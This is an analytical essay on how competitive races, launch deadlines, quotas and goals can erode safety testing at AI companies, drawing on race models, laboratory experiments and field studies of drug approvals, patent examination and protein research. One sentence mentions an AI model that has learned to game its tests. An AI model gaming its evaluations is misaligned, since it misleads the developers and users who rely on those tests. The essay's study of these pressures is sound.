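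A simple game can show what could move AI companies towards cooperation. In this version, which uses invented figures, two developers each choose whether to test carefully or hurry. If both are careful, each earns $80 million. If both hurry, each earns $40 million. If only one hurries, it earns $100 million and the careful one earns nothing. Hurrying pays more whatever the other does, so both hurry, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had been careful.

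Adding an expected penalty for hurrying, from lawsuits, fines or lost customers, changes nothing if the penalty is below $20 million. At $30 million, being careful is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Above $40 million, being careful is always better. A weak liability rule might therefore have no visible effect on testing, even though a rule twice as strong would change it completely.

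Between $20 million and $40 million, the outcome depends on trust. A developer that can prove it tests properly makes it safer for its rival to do the same. Askell and colleagues warn that distrust spreads in the same way. They also suggest increasing what companies gain by cooperating, reducing what a careful company loses if its rival cheats, and making cheating less profitable.

They doubted that the existing penalties were strong enough for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, developers may be overconfident, and much of the harm falls on people who neither buy nor develop the models. They also found little regulation aimed at AI, though there is more now, and OpenAI has a framework for complying with Californian and European law. A model's safety is still hard to judge, which weakens all the penalties, because a court or a customer has to recognise a failure before punishing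 it.

Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth so much. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and face clearer rules. If these advantages are large enough, the $10 million a week that preemption added to the cost of delay disappears.

### How AI companies differ from the racers

Most race models assume a single prize, whereas AI companies sell access to their systems month after month, and several can make money at once. A lead may also be short. Both conditions reduce the value of winning any one race. But a company then faces the same temptation to release too early each time, so the normalization of deviance has more chances to develop.

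The race to develop AI also has no known finish line. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of race as a perpetual one to stay ahead, in which companies still want to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats now can expect its rivals to retaliate later. The threat of retaliation stops working if executives believe, even wrongly, that the next model could give its owner a decisive advantage.

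Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. This is reasonable for a catastrophe, but when a company ships an unreliable chatbot, its rivals gain customers. A company therefore has less reason to fear losing the race to a careless competitor, and its own failure hurts it more. For ordinary product defects, their model probably overestimates the danger of competition.

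Finally, safety work in these models only slows a developer down or costs it money. Askell and colleagues' argument requires only that safety work add less speed than other uses of the same money. But some safety work also improves the product. A model that has learned to game its tests may be dangerous, and it also performs its tasks badly, so a company that wants to sell it has good reason to find the fault. By contrast, a customer may never notice whether the developer checked that the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. If the theory is right, competition should weaken checks for harm to other people more than checks for faults that paying customers notice.

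## Laboratory experiments on goals, time pressure and races

Race models assume that people will give up some care for a better chance of winning. In a laboratory, researchers can watch people make that trade, because they set the incentives and can count how much evidence each person gathers before answering. But the subjects are mostly students or online volunteers who play for a few dollars and whose mistakes harm nobody.

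### Guessing before a rival does

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested whether people do worse research when only the first to publish gets the credit. Their 260 players, students at Arizona State University, each saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. They could turn over one tile a second. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents, and the player then moved on to the next grid. Solo players had 20 minutes. Those who turned over more tiles per grid guessed more accurately but got through fewer grids.

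Other students played against the recorded guesses of an earlier solo player. If the recorded player had already guessed a grid correctly, a later guess earned nothing, a small-scale form of preemption. Players with a rival turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be right. The journal had accepted the analysis plan before Tiokhin and Derex ran the experiment, so they couldn't choose a favorable comparison afterwards.

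In another version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, so they could beat a rival by working faster instead of gathering less evidence. Competition didn't make them measurably faster. It led them to turn over 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy again fell by about 7 points. AI developers say they have learned to test more quickly, but in this game competition reduced the amount of testing without speeding it up. Tiokhin and Derex note that competition has made people work harder in other experiments. They speculate that their players gathered less evidence because it took less effort than solving the problems faster.

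Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that players with a rival earned less per minute, so guessing early doesn't seem to have lost them money. The extra mistakes would have harmed anyone relying on the players' answers, just as releasing a badly tested model harms its users.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The recorded rivals had played alone and, unlike real competitors, couldn't speed up in response. Players with a rival also finished as soon as they had guessed the same grids as the recorded player. Guessing quickly therefore ended the game sooner, so impatience may explain part of the difference.

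### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a longer game in which both rivals could react. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to represent a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved the player forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved the player 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

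Only the winner of a race risked a setback, which would wipe out their earnings from the race, including the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated this risk by multiplying the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half of the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

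Two players who always played safe could expect to earn about £1.18 each. In the groups with a high maximum risk, two players who always played unsafe could expect much less, but participants still chose the unsafe move more than half of the time:

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average share of unsafe moves after the first round | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
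| 10% | 97 | 64% | £1.22 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | £0.54 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | £0.14 |

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction.

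The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members took more risks than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The comparison is also weak because the researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group.

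The paper's best-known claims, that players copy a rival's unsafe move and take more risks when they fall behind, come from exploratory analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants after their predictions had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance than predicted ones are.

The evidence for copying is the stronger of the two. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607. For players whose own last move was safe, this means a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by e^0.607, or about 1.8. If such a player would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move, the chance of an unsafe one rises from 50% to about 65%.

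The preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, puts the multiplier at only about 1.3. If rivals' moves had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.057). This estimate may be too low, because two strangers come to share a level of risk-taking partly by reacting to each other.

Race position has a less consistent effect. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but only when both players had just played safe. The result was barely significant in the fullest regression (p = 0.048) and not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the coefficients suggest that those further ahead took more risks. The paper's title states that falling behind drives unsafe development,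 which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

Neither pattern shows that competition itself makes people take risks, because every participant raced one opponent for the same prize. Testing that would require some participants to make the same choices without a rival, or with less to gain from beating one. The unsafe move also paid more in each round regardless of the race (about 5p instead of 2p against a safe opponent, and 4p instead of 1p against an unsafe one), so even someone who didn't care about winning had a reason to choose it.

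Fernández Domingos and Han cite tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, or when more of the reward went to the winner. These experiments provide better evidence than the pair's own data that falling behind increases risk-taking, although the tournament results also depend on the details of the contest.

### Claiming to have met a goal

A target can also change what people report about their work. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates one minute in each of seven rounds to make as many words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do its best and gave the other two a goal of nine words a round, chosen so that only about one person in ten would reach it. Students in one of the groups with a goal also earned $2 for each round in which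 they met it.

The students then marked their own work and reported whether they had found nine words. They put their unnamed workbooks and answer sheets in separate boxes, so they had reason to think nobody could catch a false claim. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, and the researchers used the letters to match the two documents.

| Instruction | Average valid words per round | Students who made at least one false claim | False claims in rounds with exactly eight words |
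|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 5.5 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal of nine words | 5.8 | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal of nine words, with a reward | 6.2 | 30.2% | 48% |

Most students in every group were honest, but those with a goal were most likely to lie when they had missed it by one word. A release gate with a numerical threshold creates a similar temptation if the people who score the test also want the model to pass, because they can more easily justify rescoring a model that falls just short than one that fails badly.

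The result for paid goals is fairly solid. The evidence that an unpaid goal leads to lying is weaker because it depends on a lenient, one-sided test. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was also too small to rule out chance.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued more broadly in *Goals Gone Wild* that managers set too many goals and overlook the side effects. Much of the case against goals comes from scandals. In the early 1990s, Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car repair shops, and California regulators found that the shops were doing unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. They also cite the economist Michael Jensen, who described companies that shipped unfinished products to reach sales goals. His description is close to the claim about AI developers. But a list of scandals leaves out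 the companies that set demanding goals and behaved well, so it can't show how much a goal raises the risk of misconduct.

Later experiments disagree. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* linked unethical behavior to the loss of self-control caused by a series of demanding goals, and supported this with a laboratory experiment. Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment. Her 101 participants worked for five rounds with steady high goals, rising goals or an instruction to do their best. She did not find the expected effects on unethical behavior, but with only about 34 people per group, she could easily have missed a moderate effect. Her experiment also differed too much from the word game to test that result directly.

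There is much more evidence that goals raise output. Even Ordóñez and colleagues accept that hundreds of studies have found specific, challenging goals can improve performance. In the word game, students with a paid goal found 13% more words than those told to do their best, though the difference could have been due to chance. Goals work partly by making people persist, and the one-minute rounds gave students little opportunity to do that.

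A company that abandoned launch dates to protect honesty would probably lose some output, though perhaps less in safety testing than in other work. Schweitzer and colleagues cite studies in which goals failed to raise productivity on certain complex tasks, possibly because difficult goals discourage experimentation. Red-teaming a new model is a complex task that depends on experimentation.

### Testing software against the clock

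For *Time pressure in software engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020) screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. This count doesn't show the size of either effect, and the reviewers acknowledge that the results conflict. They also found that time pressure usually comes from misjudging how much work a project will take. In AI development, for example, a training run could take longer than planned and leave less time for testing.

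The experiments on testing measure effectiveness, the total number of defects people find, and efficiency, the number they find per hour. According to Kuutila and colleagues, time pressure tends to lower effectiveness and raise efficiency. In the experiment in *Time pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), people who wrote test cases and reviewed software requirements under moderate time pressure worked more efficiently, with no statistically significant loss of effectiveness.

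Testing can become more efficient even if nobody works faster, because testers tend to find the easiest defects first. In the invented example for the stopping rule, one week of testing reduces the risk of a serious defect from 30% to 18%, and four weeks reduce it to 4%. The one-week test removes about 12 percentage points of risk per week, while the four-week test removes an average of about 6.5. The shorter test therefore looks almost twice as efficient, but it leaves more than four times as much risk in the product. Users are affected by the serious defects that remain, so efficient testing helps them only if the company uses the time saved to look for more.

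Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment in which five testers with two hours each found 71% more defects than a single tester who had no time limit and took almost ten hours. Different people notice different faults, so a short test window with a large team may be better than a long one with a small team, at least for testing that people can do in parallel.

Time pressure might also change which tests people run. A hurried tester could mostly check that the software does what it should, instead of trying to make it fail. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on pathologists who work with AI, cites studies in which time pressure made criminal investigators and people making legal judgments more prone to this bias. But it also cites a software testing experiment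 by Salman and colleagues, who found no significant increase in the bias under time pressure.

The amount and kind of pressure matter too. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old theory, pressure improves performance up to a point and then harms it. Kuutila and colleagues also mention research that distinguishes urgent tasks people can complete from schedules they can't meet. The ground crew that brought the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft home worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure, but they were trying to save the astronauts. Rushing an AI release doesn't give evaluators a similar reason to concentrate on safety.

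*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) offers the hypothesis that "softer" deadlines, which let a team move an unfinished feature to the next release, may reduce or remove the effects of time pressure. If this is right, AI developers could benefit from postponing an unfinished tool or interface, though they would find it harder to postpone a dangerous ability that the model has already learned.

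### From students to release teams

Professionals may handle time pressure better than students. Kuutila and colleagues cite accounting research in which professionals performed better under time pressure and students performed worse. Experienced AI evaluators may likewise know which tests they can drop with little risk. But accountants usually know what correct accounts look like, while evaluators of a new model may be looking for behavior that nobody has seen.

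The stakes are also far smaller in the laboratory. A wrong guess about the tiles cost 15 cents, whereas an AI company could be sued and lose customers over a failed release. That risk should make the company more careful than the students, but the company could also earn far more than £2 by launching first, so larger stakes could make it either more or less careful.

In the tile game and the technology race, a player's mistakes hurt only that player. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that many real safety failures hurt other people, so the experiments may understate the danger in this respect.

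The players also acted alone, while a release involves evaluators, managers and executives. A colleague may object to a shortcut that a lone player would take, or everyone may assume that someone else has done the checking. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to cause less dishonesty where others can see what people have produced and hold them to account. If so, outside assessors with access to the test data should make false reports less likely, even if they can't get more time for testing.

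Finally, the tasks were short, and players in a 20-minute game don't have time to become exhausted or to get used to taking risks, as NASA's managers did with foam. Exhaustion may matter, because Kuutila and colleagues report that researchers in nursing linked time pressure to worse patient safety only when burnout was also high.

AI developers could run a more realistic experiment themselves. They could plant a defect in a model, give copies to several teams of professional evaluators, and randomly assign each team one, two or four weeks for testing. They could also tell half of the teams that a rival was about to launch. The developers could then measure separately how the time limit and the news of a rival affected how often teams missed the defect.

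## Field studies of deadlines, quotas and competition in other industries

Economists have used the records of drug regulators, patent examiners and scientists to study whether deadlines and rivalry make real work worse. The records show when each piece of work was finished, and later events can show how good it was. The stakes can be much higher than in laboratory experiments, since patients can die if a drug reviewer overlooks a danger, while a student who guesses wrong loses a few cents. Because the deadlines were not assigned at random, each study has to rule out other reasons why hurried work might turn out badly.

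### Drug approvals before a legal deadline

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers check the results of the drug's clinical trials. Since a 1992 law, the FDA has had target times for these decisions: ten months for most drugs and six months for priority drugs. The targets aren't binding, but reviewers are evaluated partly on how often they meet them.

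*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drug approvals bunched just before review deadlines, and that drugs approved in that period were more likely to have safety problems once on the market. A 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

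The finding is disputed. Carpenter's team had to correct some of its data after publication, and Cohen and colleagues cite two papers that challenge the result's robustness: Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008) and Schick and colleagues (2017). Nardinelli and Lanthier also co-wrote the second paper. Regulators seldom withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add their most serious warning to its label, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result.

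Deadlines that run from the date of application also make it hard to compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved earlier. Reviewers may decide the easy cases early and still be debating the difficult ones when the deadline arrives, so drugs approved at the last minute could be more dangerous even if nobody rushed.

### The December surge

Calendar dates avoid most of this problem, because December comes early in one drug's review and late in another's. Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American reviewers also approved about 45% more drugs in the last third of a month than in either of the other two.

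Cohen and colleagues think reviewers treat the end of a month or year as a natural time to finish pending applications. They know of no regulator with an annual quota for approvals, and the FDA's financial year ends in September, not December. The pattern around holidays fits their explanation. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in America, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in America or Europe. Other researchers have found similar surges in sales, court decisions and spending from expiring budgets.

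FDA reviewers can clear pending applications by approving or rejecting drugs, but some incentives favor approval. The public sees an approval at once, while the drug's harms may take years to appear. Nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented, and the company and patients may protest a rejection. The FDA also cites its number of approvals when it asks Congress for money. An AI system's launch date is likewise easier to see than the quality of the testing behind it.

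To see whether the hurried approvals were worse, Cohen and colleagues counted reports of adverse effects from manufacturers, doctors and patients. They compared drugs for the same disease that regulators had approved in the same year. The table converts their coefficients into percentages, with 95% intervals:

| Time of approval | Extra reports in the United States | Extra reports in the European Union |
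|---|---|---|
| December | 23% (0% to 51%) | 18% (6% to 32%) |
| Last third of a month | 24% (8% to 42%) | 8% (0% to 17%) |

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each drug approved that month had about 10% more reports. Cohen and colleagues can't tell whether reviewers let through more dangerous drugs or reviewed the same drugs less well. A hurried reviewer might, for example, approve too high a dose or fail to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs.

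### Other explanations for the extra reports

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the December effect could arise because reviewers save their hardest cases for the end of the year. December drugs were no more likely than others to be chemically new or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body. The effect also remained after accounting for the size of a drug's market and whether it had priority.

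Companies might also time their riskiest applications to come up for decision in a busy December, by applying in February, or in June for a priority drug. Cohen and colleagues found no matching surge of applications, and drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse reports than others. This makes it less likely that such timing explains the surge in approvals, but the evidence on safety is weaker. The 95% interval runs from about 41% fewer adverse reports to 31% more, so the effect of timing could still be as large as the safety difference it is supposed to explain.

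The reports are a poor measure of danger. Doctors and patients fail to report many adverse effects, and a popular drug collects more reports because more people take it. When Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of American prescriptions, the December effect grew to about 41%, so popularity probably doesn't explain it.

Some of the holiday results are reason for caution. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports as others, which is a large difference to attribute to a few hurried days. Drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference, even though Lunar New Year isn't a major holiday in the United States and should have no effect there. If the method shows an effect where nobody had reason to hurry, it may also exaggerate the effect elsewhere.

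One possible cause is that the analysis counts each drug once for every disease it treats, which turns about 3,300 American drugs into more than 9,000 observations. Cohen and colleagues allow for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but this doesn't fully correct for counting the same drug several times. The true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

The study also includes an estimate of how many people the December rush to approve drugs might kill. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and other drugs have about 1,200 adverse reports each. If the December drugs have 20% more, that is about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of those would be deaths, or about 1,400 people for each year's December drugs. Under other assumptions, the figure is as high as 9,000. But a report of a death doesn't prove that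 the drug caused it, so even the lower number is speculative.

The extra reports also do not prove that faster approval is bad for patients overall. If regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried approval may bring a useful drug to patients sooner. Cohen and colleagues had no data on these benefits, but they point out that a regulator who wanted to be less cautious would have no reason to do so only in December.

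### Smoothing approvals or reviewing them again

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. One is for a regulator to cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months. On their figures, this would do little in the United States, where December averages 1.95 times as many approvals as other months. It would have more effect in the other countries, where the ratio is 2.9. A cap could also delay drugs that reviewers had examined properly.

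Their other proposal is a "holding tank". Drugs approved in a busy period would be evaluated once more after it ended, for instance in early January, before going on sale. This seems the better remedy, because it adds work only to the decisions most likely to have been rushed and moves the final decision to a time when no deadline is near.

An AI developer could do something similar by launching to a small group of users on the promised date and having evaluators review the launch decision a few weeks later, before a wider release. The evaluators would need the authority to stop the wider release. If the company had already announced a date for that release, they would be working to a deadline again.

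### Patent examiners with less time

Like a deadline, a quota can shorten checks if it allows too few hours for each case. American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent, have output quotas that the Patent Office checks every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. On average, an examiner spends 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and corresponding with the applicant.

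The Patent Office gives senior examiners less time per application than junior ones. Each step up the pay scale cuts the allowance by about 10% to 15%, so an examiner who rises from grade 7 to grade 14 has roughly half the original hours. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners as promotions cut their time, using more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

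This design is stronger than comparing fast examiners with slow ones because it compares each examiner with his or her earlier self. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so a promotion shouldn't bring easier cases. Some promotions and pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, which helps separate the effect of less time from that of higher status.

When examiners had about half as much time to review applications, the rate at which they granted patents rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, an increase of roughly 15% to 28%. They also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. Obviousness rejections take especially long because the examiner may have to combine several documents to show that the invention was an easy step.

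Less time leads to more patents, and not simply to more mistakes in both directions, because the law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it. A rejection takes time to prepare and may bring an argument with the applicant, while an approval needs almost no justification. In a report that the Patent Office commissioned in 2010, one junior examiner complained, "I'm essentially fighting for my life."

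Frakes and Wasserman assessed the quality of the extra patents by checking how applications for the same inventions fared in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. After American examiners were given less time, the inventions they approved were less likely to be approved abroad too. This evidence of lower quality is indirect, because foreign examiners also make mistakes, but it is hard to explain if the extra patents were as good as the others.

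Experience is another possible explanation, because senior examiners might recognise a good invention more quickly. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat (2012) found that examiners with more years of service granted more patents, but it had no data on promotions. When Frakes and Wasserman separated the effects of experience and promotion, some of their comparisons suggested that more years of service lowered the grant rate, while promotions that cut examiners' review time raised it abruptly.

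Frakes and Wasserman have since proposed giving examiners more time. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), they estimate that doubling the current time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

The parallel with AI depends on what happens when evaluators run out of time. If a model ships unless somebody can demonstrate a serious problem, a shorter test window will push decisions towards release, just as less time pushes patent examiners towards granting patents. If evaluators must show that the model is safe, running out of time delays the release. Before the loss of Challenger, NASA had reversed this burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe.

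### A rush before each quota

Examiners also rush at the end of each quota period. Crouch (2025) charted more than a million of their decisions from 2022 to 2024 and found peaks every two weeks, with larger ones at the end of each quarter and financial year.

This rush seems to do less damage to the final decisions than a general shortage of time. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Wasserman and Frakes conclude that its main harm is delay, because examiners who hurry a review to meet a deadline often have to revise it in a later round. The paper attributes nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the Patent Office's backlog to such procrastination.

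A 2011 reform kept the two-week quotas but added bonuses based on daily measures of how long applications had been waiting. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that examiners then worked at a much more even pace and applicants waited far less, with no loss of accuracy. The study draws on more than 7 million applications filed between 2001 and 2022, according to NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*. The later peaks that Crouch found suggest that the improvement was incomplete or didn't last.

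The reform worked in an office where examiners could correct a hurried review in a later round, but no such round follows a model's last test before launch. AI evaluators could still spread more of their work over the development period by testing intermediate versions as engineers produce them. That would leave less to do in the final week, though evaluators would still have to test the version the company ships.

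### Soviet output plans

For most of its history, the Soviet Union ran its factories on output quotas. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, describes how managers dealt with them, drawing on Soviet publications and interviews with emigrants who had worked in industry. Managers earned large bonuses for fulfilling the plan and could lose them by narrowly missing it. Many factories worked slowly at the start of a month and frantically at the end, a practice known as "storming". Managers also let quality slip when that was the easiest way to meet the quota.

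The quotas weren't the only cause of the defects. Materials often arrived late, which would have caused a rush at the end of the month under almost any system, and poor materials lower the quality of goods with or without quotas. Emigrants may also have remembered the factories at their worst. Berliner's account is good evidence that managers sacrificed quality to reach a target, but it doesn't show how many of the defects the target caused.

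Soviet customers usually had to accept what they received, because goods were scarce and they had few other suppliers. AI companies' customers can go elsewhere, so a closer parallel to Soviet producers is an internal team that has to deliver a set number of features or models by the end of a quarter and never deals with users directly.

### Scientists who race to publish

Competition can create a deadline without anyone setting one. Scientists who study the shapes of proteins get most of the credit only if they publish first. To find a shape, they usually crystallize the protein, record how the crystal scatters X-rays and fit a three-dimensional model to the data. They deposit the result in a public archive, which scores each structure on objective measures, such as the finest detail visible in the data.

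In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) reasoned that the most promising proteins attract the most rivals, so they expected scientists to hurry most on the most important work. To measure a protein's potential, they predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts known before the project began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

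Only about one in ten of the high-potential projects was in a race with another team, but that rate was about 60% higher than for low-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average high-potential structure is worse than about three-quarters of low-potential ones.

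Differences in difficulty between important and other proteins seem to explain little of the quality gap, which shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, a rough guide to difficulty. Careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins could explain only part of the gap, because it fell to about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

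### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence that competition is responsible comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded scientists who try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists. Being first matters less to them. But if important proteins are harder to study, they should be harder for these groups too.

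The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work also fell as a protein's potential rose, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two declines as the effect of competition. On this estimate, competition made scientists finish high-potential projects more than four months sooner and lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. This is a better guide to the effect of racing than the raw gap of 0.7, but it could be too low because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

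These groups also finished their projects more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Their faster work wasn't necessarily worse, since their structures were about as good as everyone else's for less important proteins and better for the most important ones.

Another test compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins have more medical uses, so they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein calculate that the additional competition shortened projects by about two months and lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes that competition is the only reason quality differs between human proteins and the others, which is difficult to prove.

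One result fits less well. Structures that ended up in an actual race took about five months less than others, but they were no worse in quality. Hill and Stein point out that they could observe only the races that happened, not how threatened each scientist had felt, which makes their measure noisy. Noise should weaken the differences in speed and quality in roughly the same proportion, but the difference in quality almost disappeared while the difference in speed remained clear. Perhaps stronger teams, who do good work even in a hurry, are more likely to end up in races.

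### What scientists say they would skip

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Half read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and the other half read that this was unlikely. The biologists with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others.

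Scientists with a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their average score on a list of six checks, such as repeating the main experiments and reviewing the computer code, was 3.4% lower than that of other scientists. For repeating experiments or running additional ones, their scores were 5% to 10% lower. A survey of more than 8,000 scientists in other fields gave broadly similar results.

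Because Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, differences between the scientists can't easily explain the answers. But the project was imaginary, only about a tenth of the structural biologists invited took part, and few scientists like to admit that they would skip a check. The planned time fell by about a third while the checks hardly changed, so the scientists may have expected to work harder, to do each check less thoroughly or to cut something that wasn't on the list. Similarly, a system card that lists the tests evaluators ran, but not how much effort went into each, doesn't show how thorough the testing was.

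### Repairing the structures later

Other scientists later restored about 75% of the quality lost to racing, which Hill and Stein measured by replacing each structure with the best version anyone had deposited since. But the repairs were slow and expensive, which weakens the case for releasing early and patching afterwards. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

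In Hill and Stein's example, a careful scientist needs a year to produce a good structure. A hurried scientist produces a poor one in six months, and a second scientist must then spend a year producing a good one, because most improvements require a new crystal and new data. Hurrying therefore delays the good structure by six months and raises the total work from 12 months to 18.

They estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure seems too high as a cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, even those no better than the original. Counting only repeats that improved on an earlier structure, at their preferred price of $120,000 each, gives about $2.5 billion. Some of the scientists who made these improvements probably also had other reasons to study the protein again.

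Whether an AI company can repair its product more easily than a laboratory can redo a protein structure depends on the defect. Engineers can quickly add a filter or change a model's instructions. A fault the model learned in training may need further training and a new round of tests, which is closer to growing a new protein crystal. People use the faulty version in the meantime, as they did with protein structures. By one published standard, about 35% of structures from the competitive laboratories were too coarse for designing drugs.

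Hill and Stein suggest making the rewards for finishing first and second more equal. Some scientific journals now promise not to reject a paper merely because a rival has just published the same result. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that if a team had grown crystals of a protein, others would let that team solve the structure. The rule broke down as the field grew. The rewards for AI companies would be harder to even out, because customers decide how much a late product earns.

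### Customers who want leniency and customers who want quality

Unlike scientists, who compete for credit, companies compete for customers, so the effect of competition depends partly on what customers want. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, so many prefer a lax inspection, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station the drivers choose.

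Emissions-testing stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a clear reason to be lenient. The higher pass rate alone wouldn't prove misconduct, because stations in crowded areas might have tested cleaner cars, but the risk of losing customers makes leniency a more convincing explanation.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays. If the developer can switch to another evaluator when one keeps finding problems, evaluators have the same incentive as the inspection stations to overlook them. Developers may face this pressure directly when customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, because some refusals protect other people.

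A study of English hospitals found the opposite. In 2006, England began to let patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. The National Health Service paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many nearby competitors with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Where hospitals had more competitors nearby, patients became less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

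This is good evidence that competition can improve quality, because the comparison removes differences between hospitals that predated the reform. It would be misleading only if hospitals in crowded areas had started to improve at the same time for another reason. The result also applies to a particular kind of market, in which the patients themselves benefited from better care and the fixed price stopped hospitals from cutting quality to charge less.

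Competition made emissions inspectors more lenient but improved hospital care. Poor work mainly harms strangers in emissions testing and customers in hospitals. Race theory predicted this pattern, although two industries are too few to prove it.

### How closely these settings resemble an AI release

Unlike a drug regulator, an AI developer profits from the product it is checking. Drug approvals surge in December even though the FDA doesn't earn more when a drug reaches the market then instead of in January. An AI developer has a stronger reason to hurry, but it also has more to lose from a failure than a patent examiner, who may never hear about a bad patent again.

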